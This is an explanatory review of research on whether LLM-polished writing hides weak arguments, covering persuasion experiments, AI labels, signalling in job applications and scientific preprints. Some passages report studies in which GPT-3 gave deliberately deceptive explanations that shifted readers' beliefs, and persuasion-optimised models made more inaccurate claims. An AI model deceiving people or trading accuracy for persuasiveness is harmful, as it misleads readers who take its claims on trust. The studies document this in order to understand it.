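Nahar and colleagues also had three LLMs rate the same comments under the same labels. The labels did not reliably change the LLMs' ratings of either sound or fallacious comments, and this remained largely true when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or act as experts in logic.

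All three LLMs ignored the label, but some separated sound comments from fallacious ones much better than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of the two kinds differed by 1.2 to 1.3 points, close to the gap for human readers who saw no label. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was only 0.5 to 0.8 points, not much wider than for the most lenient human readers. These gaps are based on averages from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between comments. The unadjusted averages, which Nahar and colleagues report only for the LLMs, give gaps about half a point wider, so it is unclear whether the best LLM beat the strictest human readers. Newer LLMs have since overtaken all three.

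Human readers were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, which present two options as if there were no others, while the LLMs were most lenient towards arguments that something is good because it is natural or traditional. An LLM might therefore catch the flaw in the scales memo when a director does not. However, all three models were more confident than the humans, including when they rated fallacious comments.

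### When an LLM argues for something false

Readers in that experiment were stricter with text when it had an AI label, but people can also defer to an AI, especially one they believe is checking facts for them. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each saw 20 news headlines, some true and some false. They rated how true each headline seemed on a five-point scale, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only "This is true" or "This is false". The others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT.

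The AI's verdicts were sometimes deliberately wrong. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no detectable difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

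Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is less alarming than it sounds, because honest feedback often matches what people already think, which leaves them little to revise. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

The part of Danry and colleagues' study closest to fallacy detection concerns explanations that did not support their own conclusion. The study called an explanation logically valid if the verdict had to be true whenever the explanation was true. Readers could in principle reject an invalid explanation without knowing anything about the topic, because the verdict did not follow even if they accepted everything in the explanation. A valid explanation could still rest on an invented fact, which most readers had no means of checking.

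People believed false headlines less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, and Danry and colleagues found no sign that invalid explanations increased belief in these headlines. They suggest that some participants noticed that the verdict did not follow from the explanation, which would be encouraging evidence that readers can spot weak arguments.

The results for true headlines fit this less well. For these, the deceptive explanation argued that the headline was false. Readers who noticed the bad reasoning should have kept believing the headline, so belief should have been higher after invalid explanations than after valid ones. Estimated belief was lower instead, though the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps a confusing explanation makes people doubt whatever headline it comes with. There were only 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so each comparison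 depends on a handful of texts, and other features of those texts could have affected belief as much as their logic did.

The experiment shows that an argument from an LLM can mislead people more than a verdict without an explanation does. We can't tell from it whether fluent wording was the reason, because GPT-3 wrote these explanations from scratch and nobody compared them with rougher versions of the same reasoning.

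### An experiment on polish alone

None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI polish on fallacy detection. Chen and colleagues changed the emotional tone, Nahar and colleagues changed the label, and Danry and colleagues changed what the AI argued. The experiments on edited papers and passages did change the wording, but the researchers had no independent record of which arguments were flawed. A suitable design would combine features of all of them:

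1. Write short arguments in pairs that differ in one detail, which makes one of them sound and the other weak.
2. Write every argument in rough wording, and have an LLM polish it without changing the content. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment then check that each number, premise and qualification has survived.
3. Give each reader a mixture of sound and weak arguments in both wordings, but never two versions of the same argument. Tell all the readers the same thing about who wrote them.
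4. Ask whether the premises support the conclusion, and have readers who say no point to the problem. Someone who rejects an argument because of its spelling has not found the flaw.
5. Calculate d′ and the threshold for accepting arguments separately for each wording.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose readers catch 70% of the flaws in rough wording and 65% in polished wording. Researchers would need about 1,400 judgments of weak arguments in each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, if every judgment were independent. That would take 280 readers, each judging ten weak arguments and ten sound ones. The arguments should include several kinds of fallacy, because polish may disguise a circular argument but not a hasty generalisation.

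Researchers need to choose the wording of the rough version as carefully as that of the polished one. Polishing may help readers if the rough version is hard to follow, but if it is already plainly and correctly worded, any effect must come from the polished version sounding more professional. Testing both kinds of rough text would show when an LLM's help is useful to the reader and when it mostly benefits the writer.

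A useful third wording would be one where the LLM gets an ordinary request such as "please polish this" and nobody corrects the result. Comparing those versions with the carefully checked ones would show how much harm comes from smooth wording and how much from changes to the content.

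## Are AI-written arguments persuasive because of their style?

LLMs can write arguments that change people's minds, but this seems to depend less on style than on how much information the arguments contain. In the largest study, LLMs were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, even though more of those claims were then false. The evidence that tone or wording sways readers is weaker, and much of it comes from comparing texts that also differ in content.

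### What does a persuasion experiment measure?

In a typical experiment, people say how strongly they support a policy, read a message in favour of it, and then answer again. A randomly chosen control group reads something unrelated instead. The effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' average answers afterwards, usually adjusted for their first answers.

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, report three experiments run at Stanford University with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 wrote messages of about 200 words for policies such as a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. The control group read about subjects like the history of skiing. The LLM messages raised support by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the experiments also tested messages by ordinary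 people, which did about as well. The human messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the LLM messages, and support for the weapons ban by 2.4 points, compared with 1.8.

A sound argument should persuade readers, so a shift in opinion doesn't show that they have made a mistake. A director ought to become keener on Poland after learning that 280 of 300 Polish shops want to reorder, and much less so after learning that three shops do. Persuasion researchers measure how far opinions shift. To tell whether they shift too far, researchers would need sound and weak versions of each message, which the political experiments don't have. The LLMs in these experiments also chose their own arguments rather than polishing someone else's.

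### Are LLMs more persuasive than people?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including Bai and colleagues' first two experiments. The difference between LLM and human persuaders, measured as Hedges' g (d with a small correction for sample size), was 0.02 in favour of the LLMs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions in both groups form bell curves of equal width, a random participant from the LLM group would end up more convinced than one from the human group about 50.6% of the time. At the top of the interval, the figure would still be below 53%.

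The studies behind this average had quite different results, and about three-quarters of the variation seems to reflect real differences rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues checked whether the model, the subject or the format explained these differences, and found no clear effect of any one factor on its own. When they combined the factors, LLMs did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. But they fitted six coefficients to only 12 results, and the same analysis made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4. They warn that the combined analysis may have picked up quirks of individual studies. Two of the 12 results also came from asking readers how effective a message seemed, which is a poor substitute for measuring whether it changed their minds.

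Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and LLMs have since clearly out-persuaded people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had LLMs and people argue for UK policies in live text chats. The LLMs moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000.

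The researchers then removed one of the LLM's advantages by limiting it to replies of about 50 words at human speed. Before, it had produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. With these limits, the LLM did no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7).

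If the LLM had been winning mainly by its phrasing, it should have kept some of its lead in the shorter replies. The loss of that lead is evidence against style as the main explanation, but the evidence is limited. Elite debaters are good with words themselves, so an LLM's phrasing might still be an advantage over a manager who writes badly. A 50-word reply also leaves less room for both style and argument.

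### Do facts persuade better than rhetoric?

The best evidence on what makes LLMs persuasive comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*. They had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 LLMs, which tried to win them over. The researchers varied the size of the model, its post-training, its instructions and how much it knew about the person:

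| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Adapting the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The instructions given to the LLMs are the most relevant to style. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told some LLMs only to be as persuasive as they could, and gave others one of seven strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's own moral values. Telling LLMs to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than that basic instruction.

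The researchers also counted checkable claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between all the conditions they tested.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. The same version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate (about seven claims). The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate (about one claim).

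The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, and not what made the LLMs persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This is only mildly comforting, because the results would be the same if readers found false claims just as convincing as true ones.

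Studies disagree about whether facts persuade best. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested newer models on 19,145 people and found that telling LLMs to rely on information did not make them more persuasive overall. The instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it made GPT models less so. GPT-5 raised support for the position it argued by 20 percentage points when told simply to persuade, but by only 11 when told to use information. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers did not shift opinions more.

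Chen, Kalla and Le studied only two issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, and rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims. Their results don't overturn a study of 707 issues, but they show that telling a model to use facts changes more than the number of facts. The instruction may also make the model drier or less responsive to the person. In both studies, the researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, so something else that changed at the same time could partly explain the link between claims and persuasion.

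After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, but were not detectably more persuasive. This result is still consistent with facts being important, because at 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims should have gained them only about half a point, which the experiment was too small to detect.

### Are many claims a different problem from smooth prose?

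A true and relevant factual claim is a real reason to change one's mind, which smooth prose is not. Most of the claims in the *Science* study were accurate, so many of the people who changed their minds may have been responding sensibly to new information.

Claims take much less time to make than to check. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, but if checking a claim takes three minutes, someone who heard 22 claims would need more than an hour to check them all. Most people will therefore take most of the claims on trust. Being good at spotting fallacies doesn't help much, because good reasoning can rest on an invented figure, as it does in some of Danry and colleagues' deceptive explanations.

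A large number of claims may also impress people who don't weigh them individually. In the elaboration likelihood model, inattentive readers use the number of arguments as one of their cues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that people who felt they had learned more also tended to be more persuaded. The information may have persuaded them, or a confident stream of facts may have made them feel well informed. If the second explanation is right, readers treat a large number of claims, like polished prose, as a sign that the author knows the subject.

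True claims can hide a weak argument. If an LLM drafted the case for Poland, a director could check every figure it added, find them all accurate, and still miss that the claim about demand rests on three shops. This is less likely if the LLM only polishes the manager's own memo and adds nothing.

### How did readers describe the LLM's style?

In the Stanford experiments, about 94% of those who read an LLM message thought a person had written it. Even so, readers rated its author as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell vivid stories than the people who wrote the human messages. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, said in Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* that people attributed the persuasiveness of human messages to narrative and personal experience, and that of LLM messages to logical reasoning and clearly presented facts.

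The LLM messages contained more long words and more of the vocabulary of formal reasoning than the human ones, and they almost never used "I". Bai and colleagues estimated that seeming informed, logical and calm each helped the LLM messages a little, while seeming unique and original helped the human ones. Each effect was less than a point, and the method can't show that these impressions caused readers to change their opinions. A reader who calls an author well informed may be responding to the facts in the message rather than its tone.

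The LLM and human messages were about equally persuasive, so the LLM messages' professional style gave them no overall advantage. The human writers were amateurs, but they had strengths that the LLM lacked. Asking an LLM to polish a personal account may therefore make the author sound better informed but remove the story that made her persuasive.

The LLM messages also scored as harder to read, with an average Flesch–Kincaid grade of 12.3, compared with 11.1 for the human ones. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) had already found almost the same gap in data from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers had asked people how far they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus averaged grade 13.3, and human arguments averaged 12.2. The LLM also used a more varied vocabulary and about a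 fifth more moral language, but its arguments were about as persuasive as the human ones.

These results count against the idea that LLM arguments persuade because they are easy to read. Carrasco-Farré suggests that readers may take difficulty as a sign of substance. He also points out that the harder wording may have made the arguments less persuasive while the moral language made up for it, which would mean that ease of reading does matter. He compared averages, so he couldn't tell which explanation was right. The difference in reading level was also small, at one school grade.

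Basic writing competence probably matters. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) found that larger models wrote more persuasive single messages than smaller ones, apparently because they were more coherent and better at staying on topic. Once a model could do both, making it larger was expected to add little. The economists' ratings of edited papers may show a similar pattern, since editing seemed to help the worst-written papers most. A memo that wanders off the subject may therefore gain more from an LLM than one that is merely plain.

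### Which features go with a change of mind?

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta". Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The collection dates from 2016, so people rather than LLMs wrote the replies.

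The researchers report an odds ratio for each feature of a reply. A figure above 1 means that replies with more of that feature were more likely to change the poster's mind:

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 |
| Different vocabulary from the original post | 1.15 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 |

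The result for lists narrowly missed statistical significance. Length was the strongest predictor, but a longer reply can contain more reasons, so length is hardly a matter of style. A link may lead to good evidence or may only suggest that evidence exists, and we can't tell from these data whether posters followed it. Different vocabulary probably means the reply raised points the poster had not considered.

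Definite wording is closer to pure style, and its association with success was weak. It still matters because LLMs often make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them, as Belem and colleagues found. Dropping a "may" could make an argument slightly more persuasive while leaving its conclusion less well supported. In Chen, Kalla and Le's chatbot conversations, more hedging likewise went with smaller changes of opinion. We can't be sure that the wording was responsible in either case. Someone may write "certainly" because she has a strong case, and a chatbot may hedge more with a person who keeps raising good objections.

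Chen, Chen and Li also asked eight LLMs to predict which replies had changed the poster's mind. The predictions agreed only slightly with the real outcomes, with a kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. Definite wording did not affect the predictions, which favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Researchers who use LLM scores to show that polishing makes a text more persuasive, as Huber and Niklaus did, may therefore be measuring something that matters little to human readers.

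### Changing the style but not the recommendation

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing style by itself. Its 320 participants read short tables of facts about real individuals and decided either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation for the prediction. The others saw one written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

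The researchers used cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction whatever style they asked for. The explanations were also similar in length and reading level. Unlike the political experiments, this one had right answers, so the researchers could check whether persuasion led people to wrong ones.

The style of GPT-4o's explanations had no detectable effect on how often people were right. But people followed GPT-4o more often when it gave explanations, whether it was right or wrong. That looks like a change in response bias, meaning that people became more willing to accept whatever the AI recommended. An unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggested that the more persuasive explanations may also have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which would be a loss of sensitivity, but that analysis needs repeating.

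Following an AI that is usually right should make people slightly more accurate, even if they follow it indiscriminately. Accuracy didn't rise in the experiment, which could mean that people lost some sensitivity, or that the gain was real but too small to detect with 40 people in each version.

The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which is very different from ordinary polished prose. GPT-4o also wrote each explanation from scratch, so the versions may have mentioned different facts about the student or earner. And unlike a director reading a memo about Poland, participants could check every explanation against the table and learned the right answer after each decision.

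## Is good writing still a sign of good thinking?

Good writing used to be useful evidence of good thinking, because people who had thought carefully found it easier to write well. LLMs have made writing well easy for everyone, so good writing is now much weaker evidence. Employers and scientific reviewers seem to have adjusted fairly quickly, but they still lack the information that good writing used to provide.

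### Why readers could learn something from good prose

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an action that takes effort can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if able people find it easier to earn a degree, the effort will be worthwhile for them and not for others. Employers can then take a degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, it would reveal nothing about ability, because able and less able applicants would have the same reasons to get one.

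Good prose can be a sign of good thinking. A manager who has worked out why Poland is his firm's best market can explain it clearly on one page without much trouble. A manager who hasn't must either do the thinking, which would improve his argument, or work hard to hide the gap in his reasoning. Clear writing was never a very reliable sign, since some careful thinkers write badly and some careless ones write well, but it was still a reason to expect a better argument.

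Economists call it a "separating equilibrium" when people of different quality send different signals, and a "pooling equilibrium" when they all send the same one. An LLM can give a good manager and a bad one the same clear page in seconds, which moves them towards pooling.

### How much has the signal lost?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the loss could be. Suppose a director reads equal numbers of strong and weak arguments, and that 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones are well written. The probability that a well-written argument is strong is then

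P(strong | well written) = (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.727

Now suppose that AI raises the two shares to 95% and 90%:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments that are well written | 80% | 95% |
| Weak arguments that are well written | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that a well-written argument is strong | 72.7% | 51.4% |
| Chance that a badly written argument is strong | 22.2% | 33.3% |

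A director who still judges arguments by their writing as she used to will give a well-written one a 73% chance of being strong, which is about 21 points too high. The arguments are no worse than before, but good writing has lost most of its value as evidence because weak arguments are now well written almost as often as strong ones.

The reader can correct her overconfidence by learning the new figure, but that figure, 51%, is hardly better than a coin toss. If she accepted every well-written argument and rejected the rest, her d′, a measure of how well she tells strong arguments from weak ones, would fall from 1.37 to 0.36.

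These shares are invented, and the result depends on who uses AI most. If authors with weak arguments used it more, so that 95% of weak arguments and 90% of strong ones were well written, only 49% of well-written arguments would be strong. Good writing would then be slight evidence of a weak argument. Something like this seems to have happened with one kind of polish in scientific papers.

### Complex writing in scientific papers

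*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) uses a collection of 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

To detect LLM use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and compared the rewrites with the originals to find which words LLMs tend to favour. They used these differences to estimate how much of each later abstract an LLM had written or modified, and called a paper LLM-assisted if the share was above 10%. Their estimates agreed fairly well with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, with a correlation of 0.64 on a sample of papers.

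The researchers measured complexity by reversing each abstract's Flesch Reading Ease score, so that longer words and sentences gave a higher number. They checked which of the more than 250,000 papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average. Among papers without detected LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted papers they were less likely to be. This reversal appeared in all three archives and was due mainly to long words, and much less to long sentences. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

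The differences are small, though. The published coefficients, which adjust for field and month, imply that 20 extra points of complexity raised the odds of publication by roughly 4% to 13% for papers without detected LLM use and lowered them by about 4% to 6% for LLM-assisted papers. Twenty points is a little over half the gap between the plain and polished versions of the scales argument, so complexity was a weak signal even before LLMs. Complexity is also only one aspect of polish, and readers don't always prefer it. Economists rated papers higher after professional editors had simplified the introductions.

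Many of the newer preprints may not have had time to get through peer review by June 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore ran a second test using 28,000 referees' reports on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reports even for papers it rejects. The pattern was the same, and the differences were again small. On a scale from 1 to 10, twenty extra points of complexity were associated with a score about 0.1 higher for papers without detected LLM use and about 0.06 lower for LLM-assisted ones.

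None of this shows that using an LLM caused a paper to fail. Researchers with weak results may have relied on LLMs more heavily, and heavier use would also have made their abstracts more complex. The detector examined only abstracts, and it probably missed authors who had thoroughly edited the LLM's text. The data end in June 2024, so the LLMs are several generations old, and reviewers have had more than two years to change their habits.

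### Did the reviewers fall for it?

Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex LLM-assisted papers did worse than simple ones. They write that complex LLM language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but if it had hidden the weakness from reviewers, the complex papers should have done better. The study is therefore evidence that complex language is becoming a less reliable sign of good research, but it isn't evidence that the language fooled reviewers.

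We can't tell how the reviewers avoided being fooled. They may have judged the content separately from the wording and found it weak. They may also have recognised an LLM's style and marked papers down for it, which would have been unfair to good papers written with one. Reviewers' decisions and scores were the study's only measures of quality, so it has no independent record of which papers were good.

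### What employers used to learn from a proposal

Job applications show more clearly when writing stops being a reliable signal, because researchers can sometimes see how the work turned out. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data covered January 2021 to July 2024.

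An LLM scored freelancers' proposals, giving the most weight to how closely they engaged with the specific job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024 the figure was about $15.

Employers had been right to care about the proposals. Freelancers who spent longer reading the advertisement and writing their application produced better proposals and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The effort behind this signal was small, as the average application took about a minute and a half.

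In April 2023 a freelancing website introduced a tool that wrote proposals for freelancers. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among freelancers who used the tool, those who spent longer on their applications scored lower than those who hurried. In 2024 better proposals no longer predicted five-star ratings, but spending longer on the application still did. Employers couldn't see how long a freelancer had spent, and they could no longer infer it from the proposal.

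Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring far more than polish. Galdin and Silbert scored the two separately and found that better tailoring was worth about $27, while a group of general qualities that included clear English and a professional tone was worth only about $7. A director judging a memo might likewise have learned more from how well it dealt with her firm's situation than from how smoothly it read. But LLMs can imitate tailoring too, as the tool's high scores show.

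### Who gained and who lost?

Galdin and Silbert also modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when they could compete only on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group were hardly affected, because they got less able workers but paid them less.

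This simulation assumes a complete loss, whereas employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight. It also relies on the model's estimates of ability, which nobody could observe directly.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications for programming and marketing jobs on the same website in the months around the tool's launch. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so they could compare freelancers with and without access. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in an application matched those in the advertisement.

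Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Freelancers whose earlier applications had been generic improved most, so the tool narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers. The link between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared. The change began within a month.

The tool also hurt freelancers who wrote their own applications. Employers couldn't see who had used it, and the link between tailoring an application and getting a reply weakened by 36% even for applications written without it. For applications written with it, the link weakened by 70%, perhaps because some employers recognised the style. A freelancer who had worked hard on a proposal got less credit for it because other people could now produce something similar with one click.

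Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for new employers. The link between a freelancer's reputation on the site and getting a reply grew 22% stronger, which favours freelancers with a long record of completed jobs over those seeking their first.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled, the number completed, or what employers paid. Employers may have learned from freelancers' reputations much of what the proposals no longer revealed. One reason to doubt this is that in Galdin and Silbert's model, freelancers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Cui and colleagues also followed the market for only about five months after the launch, and the number of completed jobs doesn't show how good the work was.

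Effort may still show in some job applications. Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of those written with the tool within a minute of clicking to use it. But an extra 3.2 minutes spent editing the draft was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of getting the job, when the average chance was only 0.44%. Freelancers may have edited more carefully when the job suited them, so the editing itself may not have helped.

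Unlike a job application, an argument contains reasons that a reader can examine. An employer can check little in a freelancer's 90-word proposal, so its value lies mostly in what it suggests about the writer. But a director who examines the reasons in a manager's memo about Poland doesn't need to guess how carefully the manager thought.

### The "fluency trap"

The employers and reviewers in these studies were making decisions that mattered to them, and many had experience of the market or the subject. Casual readers may be slower to change their habits. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that people still trust fluent text as if it had taken effort to write, and distrust accurate text once they learn that an AI wrote it. They call this the fluency trap. As a remedy, they propose a panel beside the text showing how many of its claims reliable sources support,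 so that readers can rely on a signal that is harder to fake than good prose.

They tested it on 81 people, none of them experts in the subjects. Each person read three short, fluent summaries, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual they were from 0 to 10. Some summaries were true, and others contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China:

| What readers saw | True summaries | Invented summaries |
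|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| Text with a "Made with AI" banner | 6.70 | 5.04 |
| Text with a panel of verified claims | 8.08 | 3.93 |

Readers who had only the text couldn't tell what was true from what was invented. One participant said the summaries sounded "believable and well written". But every summary was fluent, so the experiment can't show that fluency caused the problem. Someone who knows nothing about Chinese dynasties would probably do no better with a clumsily written version.

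The results don't support the claim about distrust of accurate AI text either. Readers rated true summaries higher with the banner than without it. But this comparison is weak, because the true summaries in the two conditions covered different subjects.

The panel seems to have worked very well, but Zhang and colleagues had set it to always give the right answer. The result shows that people believe such a panel, but not that anyone can build a reliable one. When the researchers ran their automatic scoring system on 200 real LLM answers, a randomly chosen accurate answer outscored a randomly chosen false one only about 54% of the time. One reason is that many websites may repeat the same mistake.

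Even a perfect panel would check claims and not reasoning, so it could mark the scales memo as fully verified.

### Will the arguments themselves stand out?

If readers can no longer use the quality of the prose to tell strong arguments from weak ones, they might pay more attention to the reasoning, or they might stop trying to judge it. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal writes that he feels cynical about debate because an LLM can make a cogent-sounding case for almost any position. A former college debater, writing in The Argument's *Who is arguing for?*, agrees that AI has broken the link between good writing and good thinking, but draws a more hopeful conclusion.

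She argues that people debate in public mainly to persuade a silent audience, not each other. An LLM can make any position sound good in isolation, but the audience can still compare it with the best reply. Once everyone's case is well written, the audience will have to choose by the arguments. She also expects the worst arguments to improve, which would force the best ones to improve too.

One reader objected in the comments that LLMs are very good at writing smooth prose that seems to hold together, which makes it harder to pinpoint where an argument goes wrong. Skilled writers have always been able to hide flaws this way, but they were rare and mostly appeared in prominent debates, and now anyone can do it. The reader agreed that LLMs would help whoever was right if they found the strongest version of every case. But the reader thought the models of the time weren't rigorous enough to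 do that, though they might be within months.

Both could be right about different situations. The hopeful view depends on someone making the opposing case and on an audience with time to compare the two. A public debate or a court usually has both. The director may have neither. The manager has written a memo in favour of Poland, and nobody has written one in favour of Portugal.

By making writing easier, AI also leaves readers with more to read. On Freelancer.com, the average coding job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, while the number that employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17. Scientists posted between 36% and 60% more papers after they first used an LLM, relative to colleagues who didn't. LLMs may not have caused all of this growth, but readers with more to read will have less time for each argument. Even when two arguments are equally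 well written, the better one isn't obvious. When consultants wrote notes about the clothing company, graders' ratings hardly differed between right and wrong recommendations, even without AI.

Readers with too little time need another shortcut, and Kusumegi and colleagues fear that journal editors will turn to an author's reputation and university. They have no data showing that this has happened. The greater weight given to reputation on Freelancer.com is some support for their prediction, but a freelancer's reputation there summarises reviews of similar work. A university's name is weaker evidence of whether a particular paper is sound.

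### Are second-language authors better off?

Judging arguments by their prose was unfair to people who reasoned well but wrote poor English. Suppose that in the example with Bayes' rule, a small group of second-language authors argued as well as everyone else, but only 30% of their strong arguments were well written before AI. A reader who judged by the prose would have estimated, on average, a 37% chance that each of those arguments was strong, compared with 63% for strong arguments in general. With AI, if 95% of strong arguments in both groups are well written and the reader has adjusted, the average estimate is about 50% for both groups. Strong arguments by second-language authors are therefore rated higher than before and those by fluent writers lower, although readers have less information overall.

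Some evidence suggests that researchers whose first language isn't English benefit in practice. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted roughly 40% to 90% more papers after they began using LLMs, depending on the archive. For researchers with white names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase was 24% to 46%. Names and institutions are a crude guide to someone's first language, and posting more papers doesn't mean that each one is judged more fairly.

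The gain could also disappear. If readers mark down anything that sounds like an LLM, they will penalise the writers who most need its help. Those who avoid AI may be penalised too, because detection software often mistakes the writing of non-native speakers for AI text, according to research cited by Zhang and colleagues. And if editors start trusting famous universities instead of good English, an unknown researcher with a sound argument will still be at a disadvantage.

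## What helps readers judge the argument apart from the prose?

Readers who can no longer take good prose as a sign of good thinking need another way to judge an argument. They could rely on labels that disclose AI help, learn to recognise fallacies, ask an AI for a second opinion, restate the argument in plain words or question its author. Any of these might lead them to reject more weak arguments, but few researchers have checked whether they also reject more sound ones. If they do, they may only have become stricter.

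### Labels

Labels on AI-generated content are supposed to make readers more cautious. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the European Union's AI Act requires such labels, and two similar bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 did not pass.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. Each of 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although 92% of the people who saw one believed it.

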